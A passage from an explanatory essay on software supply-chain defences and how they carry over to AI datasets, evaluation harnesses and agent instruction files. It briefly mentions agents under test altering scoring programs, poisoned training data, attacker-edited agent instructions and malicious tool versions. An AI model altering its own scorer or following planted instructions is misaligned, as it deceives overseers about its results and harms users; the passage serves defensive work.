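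In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot version updates, though users can opt out, according to *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The new default covers many more projects than had chosen a wait. The package manager pnpm now waits one day by default, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration*. npm added a wait in February 2026, the month before the Axios attack, but users had to turn it on. Some package managers, including the standard ones for Go and PHP, still had no built-in wait when *package managers need to cool down* was last updated.

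The other controls are mostly optional. Enyedi notes that open-source communities vary widely in their use of provenance records and modern signing. Contributor scores and human-certified catalogs are still proposals.

Official guidance recommends several of these practices. Kalu and colleagues drew some of their signals from the Secure Software Development Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and from its 2024 advice on securing automated builds. They also used the SLSA anti-tampering standards and Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guidance on choosing open-source components. Common recommendations include code scanning, signing and protection against unauthorized changes to the source. Volunteers need time to follow these recommendations, so small projects may benefit more from settings that a hosting site turns on for everyone.

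### Datasets, harnesses and instruction files

These controls can be adapted to AI artifacts, although most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary software.

A developer can fix the version of a dataset by recording a fingerprint of its files and refusing to train if they change. If a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, its curators can include a fingerprint for each file they approved. Someone who later bought an expired domain could not then swap in a different file unnoticed. But some files change for innocent reasons, and rejecting them would gradually shrink the usable dataset. Fingerprints also don't protect against bad documents that were there from the start.

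Curators can publish a full list of the documents each update adds or removes and who supplied them. Reviewers could then concentrate on the latest changes. If a contributor turned out to be malicious, curators could remove everything that person had supplied, and developers could work out which of their models had trained on it. The list would not help reviewers recognize poisoned text that looks ordinary.

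The closest equivalent of a reproducible build would be for a second team to run the published filters on the same web crawl and compare the results. This could reveal documents that a curator slipped in after filtering. It would not show whether the curator chose the sources or filters in bad faith, and repeating it for a very large dataset would be expensive. A waiting period would help much less than it does with software, since the effects of poisoned data may not appear until someone trains a model on it.

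Experiments have shown that locking an evaluation harness's scoring program stops the agent under test from altering it. The program's maintainer can still change it, so a second group could write its own scorer from the published rules and use it to grade the same stored answers. If the two scorers disagreed on six answers out of 500, someone could read those six. This comparison would probably have caught the harness that recorded every script failure as a success.

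Two scorers can still make the same mistake. If the benchmark's official answer is wrong, both will mark a correct response as a failure. AI graders may also disagree for reasons unrelated to sabotage, which makes sabotage harder to spot. A second scorer is especially useful for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers have little reason to question a reassuring result.

A project can protect agent instructions by naming the people who must approve any change to them. Its agents should load only the approved version. The reviewing agent at ambient-code/platform loaded the attacker's version before anyone had approved it. The software that delivers the instructions also has to enforce the approval requirement. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but someone bypassed it.

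An approver may accept a harmful line because it looks routine, or may be the attacker. Running the agent on the same tasks before and after each edit would give other people a chance to notice a change in behavior, although it could miss an instruction that takes effect only in unusual situations.

Delaying updates can help protect users from malicious instructions that a company ships inside a product. Visual Studio Code now delays automatic updates of most extensions by two hours. A three-day delay would have blocked the Amazon Q release of July 2025, but two hours would have been too short because Amazon took more than a day to replace the release.

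The essay on free-riding recommends two reviews for text that strangers share with agents, one by the site's moderators and one by the owner of the agent that wrote the text. Kalu and colleagues add that an agent's reputation score should apply to a particular version, because agents can change quickly. The same is true of an agent's tools, since a good score for the clean versions of postmark-mcp would have been poor evidence about the malicious version that followed.
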